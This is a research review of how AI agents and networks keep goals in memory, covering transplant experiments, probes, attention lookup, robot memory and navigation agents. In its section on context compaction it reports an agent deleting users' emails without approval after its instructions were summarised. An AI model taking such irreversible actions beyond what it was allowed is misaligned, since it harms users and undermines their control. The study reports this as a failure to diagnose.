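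A cue helped when it contained text that appeared again in the biography, such as the person's full name or another exact detail. Initials, the decade of birth and cues about someone else had no effect. The model seems to store mainly a string of characters that makes a later match stand out, and to lose most of the instruction about what to do with it.

Fine-tuning made the cue far more effective. After 12,000 training episodes, an RWKV-7 model given a cue recalled 97% of the requested details from lists of 256 biographies, up from 8%. But in three of the fine-tuned models, "ignore A" still raised recall of A, by between 9 and 58 points. In a larger RWKV-7 model, it no longer did.

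If an experimenter copied the network's state after the cue "ignore A" into a run without a cue, recall of A would probably improve, as if the goal of remembering A had been transplanted. To tell whether the copied state carries an instruction or only matches A, the experimenter needs two donor runs whose cues name the same item but require opposite behaviour, such as "remember A" and "ignore A".

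### Giving an agent another room's memory

A transplant is easier to interpret when the recipient behaves in a way specific to the donor. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, ran a transplant on a transformer agent that can look back at no more than 32 recent steps and carries everything older in a summary of 1,024 numbers. When the 32-step buffer is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then empties the buffer. The summary is then the agent's only record of the past, so the design determines in advance where the memory is.

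In a T-maze with a 128-cell corridor, the cue had to last through four of these rewrites, and the agent always chose the correct end. When the researchers reset the summary at every rewrite, the agent succeeded only as often as one that always turns the same way.

The transplant used a game called Dark Key-to-Door. The agent searches a dark room of 8 × 8 squares for a key and then for a door, over repeated attempts of up to 50 moves. The key and door stay in the same places, so an agent that remembers them can go straight there on the next attempt. About halfway through the 500-step game, Wang and colleagues replaced the agent's summary with one from an agent in a different room. On its next attempt, the recipient went to the donor's key location first far more often than it did with its own summary or a blank one. It also did worse over the rest of the game than an agent with a blank summary,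 opening fewer doors.

The researchers had also trained probes that could read the key's row and column from the summary. In a third test, they left the summary in place but stopped the agent from attending to it when choosing its moves. The agent then did about as well as one that had learned the game without a lasting summary.

The transplant is better described as changing a belief than a goal, because the agent's goal in every room is to reach the key and then the door. The experiment also doesn't separate the key's location from other information, because the researchers moved the whole summary, including anything it held about the door.

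### A robot that can still read its instruction

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemJev*, tried several interventions on a robot's memory. A vision-language model uses camera images to choose the next subgoal, such as lifting a particular cup, and a second network carries it out using only the current observation. The vision-language model can attend to the last eight camera frames, and anything older reaches it through a recurrent state. The table gives the robot's success rate in percent on 16 simulated tasks, which involve counting repeated actions, tracking hidden objects, recalling earlier events and imitating a demonstration.

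| What the state contains | All tasks | Counting | Hidden objects | Earlier events | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Only the last eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| The demonstration but none of the robot's own actions | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Everything except the demonstration | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
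| The state from another episode of the same task | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |

The instruction stays visible throughout. The vision-language model can attend to it at every decision, the second network receives it as text, and the recurrent state also contains it. A robot with the wrong recurrent state can therefore still read the instruction, so these results can't show where the robot stores it.

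An instruction sometimes leaves out the target. For example, it may say to put a cube on the third target from the demonstration, and only the demonstration shows which target that is, so the demonstration is the cue. Success on the imitation tasks fell from 47.5% to 10.5% when the state did not include the demonstration. Success barely changed on the counting tasks, which have no demonstration.

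The swap is harder to interpret. The robot did better with another episode's state than with a state rebuilt from eight frames, especially on the counting tasks. The donor state came from the corresponding point in an episode of the same task, so it probably still indicated roughly how far the task had progressed. But Park and colleagues report only whether the robot succeeded, so we can't tell whether a robot that failed after the swap was pursuing the donor's target or had become confused.

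### A changed action is not enough

One way to test whether the network holds the goal is to give it two histories that call for different actions, then score each action it produces against both. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) do this in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* for robots whose present observation can't reveal the right choice. In one task, the robot takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray, when that tray and another candidate are both empty. The researchers construct two histories, one for each tray, that end in identical camera images, joint positions and instruction. They then run the policy with each memory and check which tray its action favours.

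The score is +1 if an action favours the tray that its own history calls for, −1 if it favours the other tray and 0 if it favours neither. If Y₀ and Y₁ are the scoring rules for the two histories, and A₀ and A₁ are the actions the robot chose with each memory, then the average of

½[Y₀(A₀) + Y₁(A₁)]

is 1 for a robot that always follows its memory correctly. It is 0 for one that always picks the same tray, however much its exact movements differ.

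The main results concern a policy called Mem-0, which had completed the block-returning task in 20 of 20 ordinary episodes. The researchers also tested a later decision in a task where Mem-0 has to swap two blocks using three trays.

| | Returning a block | Swapping two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of histories | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
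| Choices that matched the history | 73% | 50% |
| Average score | 0.529 | 0 |
| Pairs correct in every test | 20 | 0 |

In the swapping task, the robot never used its memory to choose a tray. It went to the same tray with either memory, by slightly different paths. The action changed slightly more than in the first task, so judging by that measure alone would make memory seem slightly more important in the swapping task.

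When the robot had to return a block, its memory usually guided it towards the right tray. The scores imply that it favoured the wrong tray in about 20% of choices and neither tray in about 7%. Each pair was tested with two histories and three random seeds, so it needed six correct choices to count as correct in every test. If the errors had been independent, about 10 of the 64 pairs would have passed, so the errors must have been concentrated in particular pairs. The average also hides how poorly the robot did with one of the four trays. It chose correctly only 11.5% of the time when the block had come from that tray, compared with at least 86.5% for each of the other three.

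### What a transplant needs

The same researchers also replaced the robots' memory in the middle of ordinary episodes of the block-returning task. When the new history pointed to the other tray, the robot eventually went for the donor's tray in all 48 runs of Mem-0 and all 48 runs of a second policy, and it never completed the original task. This is much more consistent than the 20 out of 64 above, partly because here the researchers waited to see which tray the robot finally approached.

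When Mem-0's history was replaced early in an episode, its next movements favoured neither tray in any of the runs, but in every run it later followed the new history. An experimenter who looked only at the next action would have concluded that the transplant had failed.

Replacing a robot's memory can itself disturb the robot. To check for this, Zhang, Xiang and Chen replaced a run's history with a reconstruction of the same history, and the robot still succeeded in 48 of 48 runs with one policy and 47 of 48 with the other. They also tried clearing the memory. The robot moved towards the donor's tray 58 to 67 percentage points more often after a transplant than after clearing, so the donor's information had an effect beyond the loss of the robot's own. Park and Yang's transplants from a run with the wrong key, and the blank summaries in the key-and-door game, are similar controls.

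Two histories can also differ in ways unrelated to the goal, so the researchers gave the robot histories with the same original tray but different detours. It chose correctly about 75% of the time after either detour, which suggests that it was responding to the tray. A transplant between two arbitrary runs lacks this control. The runs may differ in length, where the agent has been and how it moved, and any of these could change its behaviour.

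A test of how memory affects the policy's movements must also hold constant its current inputs and the random numbers it uses to generate those movements. On a physical two-armed robot, changing only the random seed altered the joint angles by 0.0674 radians on average, while changing only the memory altered them by 0.0076. Without a shared seed, the noise would have been about nine times as large as the effect of memory. The robot also used its memory poorly. It selected the correct tray in 6 of 32 attempts, and repeating a run with identical starting conditions did not reliably reproduce its direction.

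With these controls, an experimenter can test which part of the memory matters. Mem-0 stores 30 recent observations and one older entry, called the anchor, which occupies 4,096 of the memory's 126,976 bytes. The researchers erased the whole memory during the block-swapping task, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored either the original anchor alone or the whole memory. The robot succeeded in 6 of 36 episodes without restoration and in 20 of 36 after either kind of restoration, compared with 26 of 36 when the memory was not erased.

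By the time of the repair, the robot had refilled the other 30 entries with new observations, so the anchor was the only difference between the damaged memory and the restored one. The anchor therefore holds something the robot needs to finish the task. But the repair doesn't show that the anchor encodes which tray to choose, because the researchers restored each robot's own anchor. To test that, they would have to insert an anchor from a run that called for a different tray and see whether the robot went to that tray.

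## Transformers that look back at the instruction

Like the anchor in Mem-0's memory, every input in a transformer's context stays unchanged as new ones arrive. The agent can therefore look up its goal whenever it needs to, as long as the goal's token is still in the context.

### How attention fetches an early token

At each layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. All three are lists of numbers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains how attention uses them. The model multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token it can see, and a larger product means a closer match. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds up the values in proportion to the weights. For the current token t and an earlier token i,

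weight(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)
output(t) = Σ_i weight(t, i) × v_i,

where d is the length of the queries and keys.

In a T-maze, training can make the query at the junction match the key of the sign. The value differs between a "left" sign and a "right" sign, and the later layers turn that difference into an action. If the sign's score is 8 and each of 50 other tokens scores 0, the sign gets 98% of the attention weight. With 1,500 other tokens it gets 67%, and a score of 11.4 would bring it back to 98%. The score needed to keep the same weight therefore grows only with the logarithm of the delay.

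The tokens in the corridor don't have to hold any information about the sign. A probe on the activity at a corridor token might therefore find no trace of the sign even though the agent will turn correctly, just as a recording of silent neurons would miss a synaptic trace. Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so nothing that comes later can change the sign's stored keys and values. For the same reason, they can't include anything the agent learned afterwards.

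The best-known lookup mechanism in language models is the induction head. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes it as a composition of two attention heads (a head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel). When a token appears a second time, the heads find its earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. If a prompt contained "target water" and the agent later wrote "target", the heads would copy "water".

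An old token may come to hold more information than the original input. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines transformers that learn a task from earlier steps in their context. Probes on the tokens for those steps could decode whether each step lay on the path to the reward. Probe accuracy rose in earlier layers for the steps nearest to the reward and farthest from it, and in later layers for those in between, where the model has to combine more information. When choosing an action, the model may attend to a stored token that matches its current location and encodes that the step was on the path.

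A transformer can read the goal directly from the cue token or from a copy in a later token. A researcher could test which it does by blocking attention from the token where the agent chooses a turn to the cue token. If the agent's accuracy then falls to chance, it was reading the cue directly. If it still turns correctly, some later token must hold a copy.

### A key or a ball

Bloom and Bailey (2023) studied an early toy case in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. MemoryDT is a small transformer that plays the grid game MiniGrid Memory. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and must go to the matching object at the end. The correct turn depends on the starting object and the arrangement of the two objects at the end.

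| Starting object | Key on the left, ball on the right | Ball on the left, key on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Left | Right |
| Ball | Right | Left |

This pattern is called an exclusive-or. Changing either fact alone changes the correct turn, so an agent that knows only one of them can do no better than guess. The cue names an object to find, whereas the sign in a plain T-maze gives a direction.

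MemoryDT is a *decision transformer*, which learns by predicting the next action in recorded episodes. Each step has three tokens, for the reward still to come, the observation and the action. The reward comes from the recordings during training, and the experimenter chooses it when running the model. The model usually goes to the matching object if the experimenter sets the reward to 0.892, the highest possible, and to the wrong object if they set it to 0. The reward token therefore indicates at every step whether to match or mismatch, and the model has to remember only whether it saw a key or a ball.

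The model has three layers and a context of 26 tokens, which fits nine steps except for the last step's action. On the best route, the agent moves forward four times and then turns, so the first observation is still in the context when it chooses the turn.

Each observation covers 7 × 7 squares, with 20 possible features per square, such as "key", "ball" or "green". The model represents it as

O = Σ x(i, j, c) w(i, j, c),

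where x is 1 if feature c is present at square (i, j) and 0 otherwise, and each w is a learned vector of 256 numbers. A key on one square and a key on another have separate vectors, so the model has to learn that they can mean the same thing.

No linear readout of this sum can give the correct turn. If the starting object a and the arrangement b are each coded as 0 or 1, any score s that is linear in both satisfies s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0). The two cases on the left require one turn and the two on the right require the other, so for the sign of s to give the turn, one side would have to be positive and the other negative. The model therefore has to combine the two facts in its later layers.

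### The instruction feature

Bloom and Bailey compared the directions of the learned vectors and found groups that made sense in the game. One group contained the vectors for keys and balls on the squares where the starting object can appear, whether the agent is still at the start, has turned early or is looking back from the end of the corridor. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and two components explained 85% of the variance in this group. The first separated keys from balls wherever the agent saw them, so they called it the instruction feature. They could not interpret the second with confidence.

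The objects at the end of the corridor formed another group, in which two components explained 84% of the variance. One component reflected the arrangement as seen from the start of the corridor, and the other reflected it as seen from the end.

These percentages come from a handful of vectors that the researchers had grouped because they looked related, so the interventions are better evidence. If the starting object was a key, Bloom and Bailey added the vectors for balls on two other squares from the group to the first observation, and they added keys if it was a ball. The training data contained no such observation. They then measured how far the decoys moved the model towards the opposite turn:

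effect = (D_decoy − D_original) / (D_swapped − D_original).

D is the model's score for "left" minus its score for "right" at the end of the corridor, and "swapped" means that the starting object was actually replaced with the other one. Two decoys usually had 80% to 90% of the effect of a true swap, and at most 92%.

The decoys probably had less effect than a true swap because they shifted the instruction feature less. If a key in the starting position contributes +1 and a ball contributes −1, exchanging them changes the feature by 2. Two decoys contributing −0.8 each would move it from +1 to −0.6, a change of 1.6, or 80% of the swap's. But simple addition doesn't explain why a single decoy had about half the effect in some cases and almost none in others. In one case, a key had an effect of 0.43 on one square and 0.03 on the other.

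Bloom and Bailey also changed the feature directly, without adding objects. The model's preference for left or right followed much the same curve as it had with the decoys, which is good evidence that the decoys worked through this feature. The decoys also worked on a second model with a slightly different design, sometimes with a stronger effect than a true swap. Both models learned from the same recordings, so they may have picked up the same regularities.

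Reversing the feature usually reversed the turn, but not when the key was on the left, the ball was on the right and the reward was set to 0.892. Bloom and Bailey didn't explain this exception, but an earlier post on the model, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, suggests a reason. In this arrangement, an agent that started next to a key turns right twice, which brings the starting object back into view, and then right once more to face the key, rather than simply turning left. An agent that started next to a ball also turns right, because the ball is there. Both agents turn right first, so reversing the feature can't reverse that turn.

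The same arrangement shows that MemoryDT sometimes checks the cue in the maze again although it still has the cue in its context.

### From the first frame to the turn

All of these edits changed the first observation's vector before any layer had processed it. On the ordinary route, that vector is the model's only source of information about the starting object. Changing it would therefore change the turn whether the model retrieves that information at the end of the corridor, copies it from token to token, or computes the turn immediately.

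The last possibility matters because the agent can see both objects at the end of the corridor from where it starts, so the first observation contains everything it needs to choose between left and right. The later layers could combine the goal with the object's location at that observation's token, and the model could then retrieve "turn left" instead of "key". It would be remembering a planned movement, even though the researchers had found a clear representation of the goal at its input.

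The earlier post gives some evidence about the route the information takes. With the reward set high, a head in the first layer attended from later observations and actions back to the first observation. In one arrangement, replacing the starting key with a ball changed the difference between the scores for "left" and "right" from −0.066 (almost undecided) to −8.275 (a strong preference for right). Activation patching indicated that the information had moved directly from the first observation to the token from which the model predicts the turn.

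If this happened in the first layer's attention, the information left the first observation before any nonlinear layer could combine the object with the arrangement. The information passed on would then be the object, which is the goal, rather than the turn. But this is one arrangement in one small model, and the post describes the work as unfinished. In the later post, Bloom and Bailey still leave the circuits that use the instruction feature for future work.

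Hiding the objects at the end of the game until the agent reached them would help. The first observation could not then contain the correct turn, so the agent would have to retrieve the starting object or a copy of it.

The evidence that the goal is separable is somewhat better. Reversing the instruction feature usually made the model take the correct turn for the opposite object, given the actual arrangement at the end, so the model must have kept its information about that arrangement. Bloom and Bailey did not check whether the edit disturbed anything else.

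### When the cue leaves the context

Ni and colleagues distinguish how many recent steps a policy can see from how many its actions depend on. The second number can't be larger than the first, so an agent that needs a cue from before its context begins has to carry information about it forward.

*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov et al., 2026) introduces RATE, a transformer that divides an episode into segments and carries a few learned vectors, called memory tokens, from each segment to the next. Each segment has one copy of these tokens at the front and another at the back. Every token in the segment can read the memory by attending to the front copy. The back copy can attend to the whole segment, and the network uses it to write the next memory. RATE also reuses some stored activity from earlier segments. It can look things up within a segment, but between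 segments it depends on a state of limited size, as a recurrent network does.

RATE always chose correctly in T-mazes of the lengths it had trained on, up to 900 steps. It still did well at 9,600 steps, or 28,800 tokens. An ordinary decision transformer chose correctly only about 50% of the time once the cue had left its context.

An agent that succeeds half the time could be guessing, but Cherepanov and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer had a slight bias and always made the same turn. They suggest a test for memory that adds up two probabilities:

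P(correct turn | first cue) + P(correct turn | second cue).

Without memory, the two probabilities sum to 1, for the same reason that such an agent succeeds half the time in a plain T-maze. A sum above 1 means that the cue still affects the turn. In a simplified version of the task, agents were tested on episodes twice as long as the context. During training, the ordinary transformer's two probabilities had a correlation of −0.97, so it improved after one cue only by getting worse after the other. For RATE, the correlation was +0.80.

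To see where RATE stored the cue, the researchers replaced its memory tokens with random noise. Success in the T-maze fell to 50%, though the agent still walked to the junction. They concluded that the memory tokens hold the cue and the transformer's layers handle general behaviour such as navigation. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge from this maze. The agent needs no memory to reach the junction, because it only has to go forward until a flag in its observation marks it, so noise in the memory tokens could hardly have disrupted its navigation. Swapping in the memory tokens from a run with the other cue would be a stronger test than adding noise.

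Where the goal is stored also depends on the task. In a video game, the agent sees a red or green pillar that disappears after 45 steps, and must then collect objects of the same colour. Adding noise to the stored activity hurt performance more than adding noise to the memory tokens. The ordinary decision transformer scored 42.3 when the pillar had been green and 7.2 when it had been red, while RATE scored 44.7 and 38.2. Once the ordinary transformer has lost the cue, it seems to fall back on a preference for green stored in its weights.

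An agent with a short context could keep the colour in that context by always collecting the colour it collected last. Cherepanov and colleagues point out that this is unstable, because one mistake puts the wrong colour into the context and the agent may then go on collecting it.

RATE's memory can also lose the cue while the network processes segments that contain nothing new to remember. To prevent this, the network filters each update with another attention step, in which the old memory supplies the queries and the proposed new memory supplies the keys and values. With an effective context of 150 steps, RATE succeeded in 90% of 900-step mazes with this filter and 61% without it. Swapping the roles of the old and new memory reduced success to 51% even in 150-step mazes.

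Cherepanov and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much of the memory survives a filtered update. If α measures how closely the new vectors align with the old ones, up to a maximum of 1, and there are m memory tokens, the guaranteed fraction is

1 − √(2(1 − α/m)).

With one token and α = 0.9, that is 55%. With two tokens it is 0 even if the alignment is perfect, and with more it is negative. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a memory of several tokens, and the comparison with and without the filter is better evidence that the filter works.

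### What agents write in their notes

Language-model agents face the same limit on long tasks. When the history no longer fits, the agent or the program that runs it replaces the history with something shorter. Engineers call this context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that compaction can lead to decisions inconsistent with the original conversation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The compaction summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 where the restriction was missing. Repeating the restriction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from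 30 to 13. In one example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a restored restriction may conflict with an altered goal.

The program can avoid compressing the instruction. In the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write an agent's policy as a = π(o, m, Q), where o is the observation, m is what the agent retrieves from memory and Q is the task. Q normally stays fixed throughout the task and is not part of the memory. One design in *FOCUS* (2026) does this by leaving the original request untouched and putting the agent's notes after it. Such an agent can still read its goal, so its notes need to contain only what it has done and learned.

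Researchers can test a coding agent's notes by changing them. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to save notes in files while it shopped, repaired software, researched questions and built machine-learning models. When the program has to replace the context, the agent writes a note of up to 8,192 bytes. The program then clears the conversation, restores the task instructions and gives the agent the note's location.

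The researchers continued each run from its first replacement in three ways, with the original notes, with blank notes, and with notes of similar length from another task of the same kind. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank notes and by 11.5 with the other task's notes. The largest drop with blank notes was 29.4 points, in shopping, and the largest with another task's notes was 16.7 points, in the research questions.

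In most of these tasks, the loss comes from missing information about progress rather than a missing goal, because the agent can reread its instructions. A note from a software repair, for example, recorded which method the agent had added, what its test had shown and what to do next. It also restated the objective, which was already in the instructions. In a machine-learning task, the agent saved a template without filling it in, but it then found its unfinished program in the workspace, repaired it and submitted a valid result.

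In the shopping task, by contrast, the notes hold part of the remembered goal. The customer makes six purchases in separate sessions and may later ask for a curtain in the colour that their earlier choices implied. By then the program has cleared the session in which the customer chose black, and the restored instructions don't mention the colour. The notes also record earlier purchases and the remaining budget, so we can't attribute the whole 29.4-point drop to lost preferences.

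The shopping tasks would allow a better test. The test set has 64 pairs of episodes, and within each pair the later requests and products are the same but the correct purchase differs. If the notes were swapped within a pair, an agent that followed the swapped notes would buy the product that was correct in the other episode. Luo and colleagues matched donors by note length and reported only the change in success, so we can't tell what a failing agent was pursuing, as with the robots given another episode's state.

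## Goal and map in the memory of navigation agents

The shopping agent's notes hold both the customer's colour preferences and the remaining budget, so swapping the notes changes both. A navigation agent's hidden state poses the same problem, because it may hold the destination along with the agent's position, the walls and the places it has already searched. The goal is separable only if an experimenter can replace the destination without changing the rest.

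### A test for separability

Suppose the hidden state is a sum:

h = A g + B m + noise.

Here g lists the goal variables, such as the target's coordinates, and m lists the map variables, such as the agent's own position. Each column of the matrix A is the change in h when one goal variable rises by 1, and each column of B is the change in h when one map variable rises by 1. To replace goal g with goal g′, the experimenter adds A(g′ − g) to h, which is the same vector wherever the agent is.

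In the simplest case, every column of A is at right angles to every column of B (AᵀB = 0), so changing the goal doesn't move the state along any direction that encodes the map. Golipour and colleagues report roughly this arrangement in rats.

Right angles make the goal easier to edit, but it can be separable without them. Let g be +1 for a target on the left and −1 for one on the right, let p be the fraction of a corridor that the agent has covered, and let the state be two numbers:

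h = g × (1, 0) + p × (0.6, 0.8).

Without noise, two linear probes recover both variables exactly, with g = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and p = 1.25h₂. If the target is on the left and the agent has covered 40% of the corridor, h is (1.24, 0.32). Suppose an experimenter changes the goal probe's output to −1 by moving the state along the probe's own weights, (1, −0.75). This adds (−1.28, 0.96) to h, giving (−0.04, 1.28). The position probe then outputs 1.6, which is past the end of the corridor. An agent that turns when p reaches 1 would turn immediately and hit the wall.

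Adding (−2, 0) instead gives (−0.76, 0.32), and the probes correctly read −1 and 0.4. So the goal is separable, but the probe's weights don't point in the direction in which the network writes it. The probe has to cancel the part of the position signal that overlaps with the goal, so its weights depend on B as well as A. An experimenter can find the right direction by comparing runs with different goals at the same position.

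Accurate probes for goal and heading don't establish that the state is a sum of a goal vector and a heading vector. Suppose the target is to the west (g = +1) or the east (g = −1), the agent faces north (p = +1) or south (p = −1), and the state is (g, p, gp). The agent uses the third number to turn, left at +1 and right at −1. Probes on the first two numbers are perfect, and their weights are at right angles. But if the experimenter changes only g from west to east, the goal probe outputs "east" while the agent still turns west. To redirect the agent, the experimenter must also flip the third number, which means lowering it when the agent faces north and raising it when the agent faces south, so no single vector works for both headings.

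With two goals and two positions, a mixed term shows up in the average of

h(g₁, m₁) − h(g₂, m₁) − h(g₁, m₂) + h(g₂, m₂).

This is 0 if the state is a sum, and (0, 0, 4) in the example. The network has to do some mixing of g and p before the agent acts because the goal's effect on movement depends on where the agent is, as in the arena of Kumar and colleagues. If the network recomputes the product from g and p at every step, editing g takes effect one step late. If it carries the product forward instead, the edit may never take effect.

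A full test would therefore change the stored goal at several positions and check that the agent heads for the new target without bumping into walls or stopping in the wrong place. It would also change the map and check that the agent keeps pursuing the same goal.

### Agents that receive the goal at every step

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to find their way through simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. At every step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to the start. It can detect a wall only by trying to move and failing. Because the goal and its own position are always in the input, the agent needs memory mainly for the layout.

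The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in new houses. Without memory they almost never reached it, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned its shortest paths, storing the map in their weights, and never succeeded in a new house.

The researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's hidden state. They scored each plan by the area it shared with the true plan, divided by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the hidden states of an untrained network led along the same paths. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the agent's hidden state were enough to determine, with 96% accuracy, whether its last step had ended in a collision.

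The results were mixed for agents with a depth camera, which have less need to remember walls because they can see them. The untrained network's states gave slightly better floor plans by the overlap score, but the trained network's states gave better ones by another measure.

Wijmans and colleagues then gave the first agent's final state to a second agent, which made the same journey again. They measured efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failures counting as 0. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. Second agents that started with a blank state scored about 13 points lower than those given the first agent's state, so the memory accounts for a little over half of the 22-point gain. Because the researchers had trained the second agent to use such states, the experiment shows that the state contains useful information about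 the house, but not that the first agent was using it.

The transplanted memory did not need to contain the goal, because the second agent received the goal's coordinates at every step. The memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the target back to the start. The remembered layout is therefore useful for more than one destination, although both were on the path the first agent had walked. Sending the second agent to a third place would be more informative, because a goal left over in the memory might draw it towards the old target.

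In a harder version, the second agent had no readings of its position or heading, but it could still often complete journeys of up to 5 metres. Wijmans and colleagues describe this as navigation without external information. However, they don't list removing the goal's coordinates among the changes, so it isn't clear that the agent was remembering the destination.

The agent's memory of the house also seems to depend on where it is going. The researchers marked detours by hand in 216 episodes, and 62% of the episodes had at least one, with an average length of 101 steps. Networks trained to predict the agent's earlier positions from its current state made larger errors for steps on a detour. They concluded that the agent keeps the parts of the layout relevant to its goal and forgets the rest.

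This complicates a test of separability. If an experimenter replaces the goal halfway through an episode, the agent may do badly because its map lacks the rooms it now needs, even if the edit left the map untouched. The forgetting might also come from the loop in the path rather than from the goal, since a detour brings the agent back to where it was. One could check this by leading the agent along the same path with two different goals in its input.

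*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) looks for the individual units that carry such information. The agents have a GRU with 512 units. Some search simulated rooms for a kind of object, such as a bowl, and others head for a point whose distance and direction they receive at every step. The researchers trained decision-tree models to predict facts about the target and the room from the GRU's activity. They ranked the units by how much each one changed the prediction, on average, when included alongside other units. Then they fixed the top units at their mean values and let the agent run.

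In the object-searching agent, holding constant the 10 units that best predicted whether the target was in view made paths much less efficient, and did more damage than holding 50 random units constant. Doing the same to the units that best predicted whether the way ahead was clear reduced efficiency less, and the agent found its target more often. Whether the target is in view depends on both what the agent is looking for and what it can see, so predicting this does not show that a unit holds the goal. A unit that holds the goal would have to take different values when the target is a bowl and when it is a lamp, even with neither in sight.

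The distance to a target has the same problem. If the target is at t and the agent is at p, then

‖t − p‖² = ‖t‖² − 2 t·p + ‖p‖²,

and the middle term is a product of goal and position. A unit that tracks this distance therefore mixes the two by definition.

In the point-seeking agent, fixing the activity of the 50 units that best predicted the distance from the start reduced success almost to zero. Six of these were also among the 50 best for the distance to the target, and fixing those six alone drastically reduced success. The overlap is weak evidence that the network stores goal and position in the same units, because two random sets of 50 out of 512 would share about five. Dwivedi and colleagues also found that the highest-ranked units for distance from the start had almost constant activity, so they could have carried little information about it. The results better support the conclusion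 that the agent depends on a few units for information about its target. The researchers measured the agent's performance after each ablation but did not test whether a probe could still read the rest of the map.

An agent whose goal changes often needs a map that covers more than its current target. In the Memory Maze, from *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2023), the border of the agent's image always shows the colour of the object it must find next. After each success the border changes colour, while the walls and objects stay where they are. An agent that forgot everything irrelevant to its current target would have to search again for the next one. In the smallest maze, which has three objects, the best agent collected 33.2 targets per episode, close to the 34.8 collected by a program given the full maze layout from the start. The agent could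 hardly have done so without a map of all three objects' locations. In the largest maze, the best agent of 2023 collected 17.7 targets per episode, compared with 67.7 for a human player.

Pasukonis and colleagues also provide a test in which probes predict the walls and the objects' positions from a model's internal state. The model learns from recordings of a scripted program that walks to random points, so the test measures how well a model remembers a maze when it has no goal. Linear probes were too weak, so the standard probe has four hidden layers. It also receives the agent's position and direction.

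That is a reason to be cautious about the sum h = A g + B m. If only a nonlinear probe can recover the walls, there may be no fixed direction in h that an experimenter could use to move a wall. A linear probe may fail because the state records walls relative to the agent. Converting them to fixed coordinates would then require combining them with the agent's heading, which is a nonlinear operation.

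### Goals that the agent finds or sees once

In the studies above, the agent never has to remember what it is looking for. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) has agents discover the goal themselves. In its four-armed I-maze, the goal stays in an alcove at the end of one arm for the whole episode, out of sight until the agent gets there. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it restarts in the central corridor and has to come back. An agent with two LSTM layers took 10.7 seconds to find the goal the first time and 2.7 seconds on later visits. An agent without recurrent memory took 9.3 seconds the first time and 9.0 seconds on later visits.

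As with the treasure in the T-maze, the goal's location is also a fact about the maze, so changing it could count as changing either g or m.

The two-layer agent hints at how a network might separate the goal from the plan for reaching it. Mirowski and colleagues plotted the activity of the layer that chooses the actions, using t-SNE, a method that places similar states close together. In an agent with a single LSTM, the states formed four clusters, one for each arm. In the two-layer agent, they formed two clusters, each shared by a pair of diagonally opposite arms. The routes to both arms in a pair consist of the same moves, for example going straight and then turning left twice. So this layer seems to hold one of two plans, and the researchers suggest that the other layer supplies the current goal.

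The evidence for the other layer is indirect, because the plot covers only the layer that chooses the actions. A linear probe on the action-choosing layer read the agent's position with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% in the single-LSTM agent. This fits the idea that the action-choosing layer treats opposite halves of the maze alike. A direct test would be to copy only the other layer's state from one episode into another whose goal is diagonally opposite. If Mirowski and colleagues are right, the agent should then go to the arm that held the goal in the first episode.

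Foraging agents have no single target. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes ForageWorld, an arena of 96 × 96 squares in which an agent must eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only 9 × 11 squares at a time. It first explores widely, then returns to food patches it found earlier. Linear probes could predict the agent's past and future positions, up to 50 to 100 steps away, from the state of its 512-unit GRU.

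A probe could predict future positions better than chance from the agent's current position alone, since an agent near the eastern edge will tend to be farther west later on. Successful prediction is therefore not enough to show that the agent stores a destination. To find one, the researchers would need to compare visits to the same square that lead to different patches. They report that past and future positions depend on overlapping sets of units, which diverge at longer intervals, so those intervals would be a natural place to look.

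The probes also worked only because the agents had an extra task during training, which was to report their position relative to the start. For agents trained without it, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Yet Simmons-Edler and colleagues saw little change in how these agents moved. An agent may therefore remember places in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

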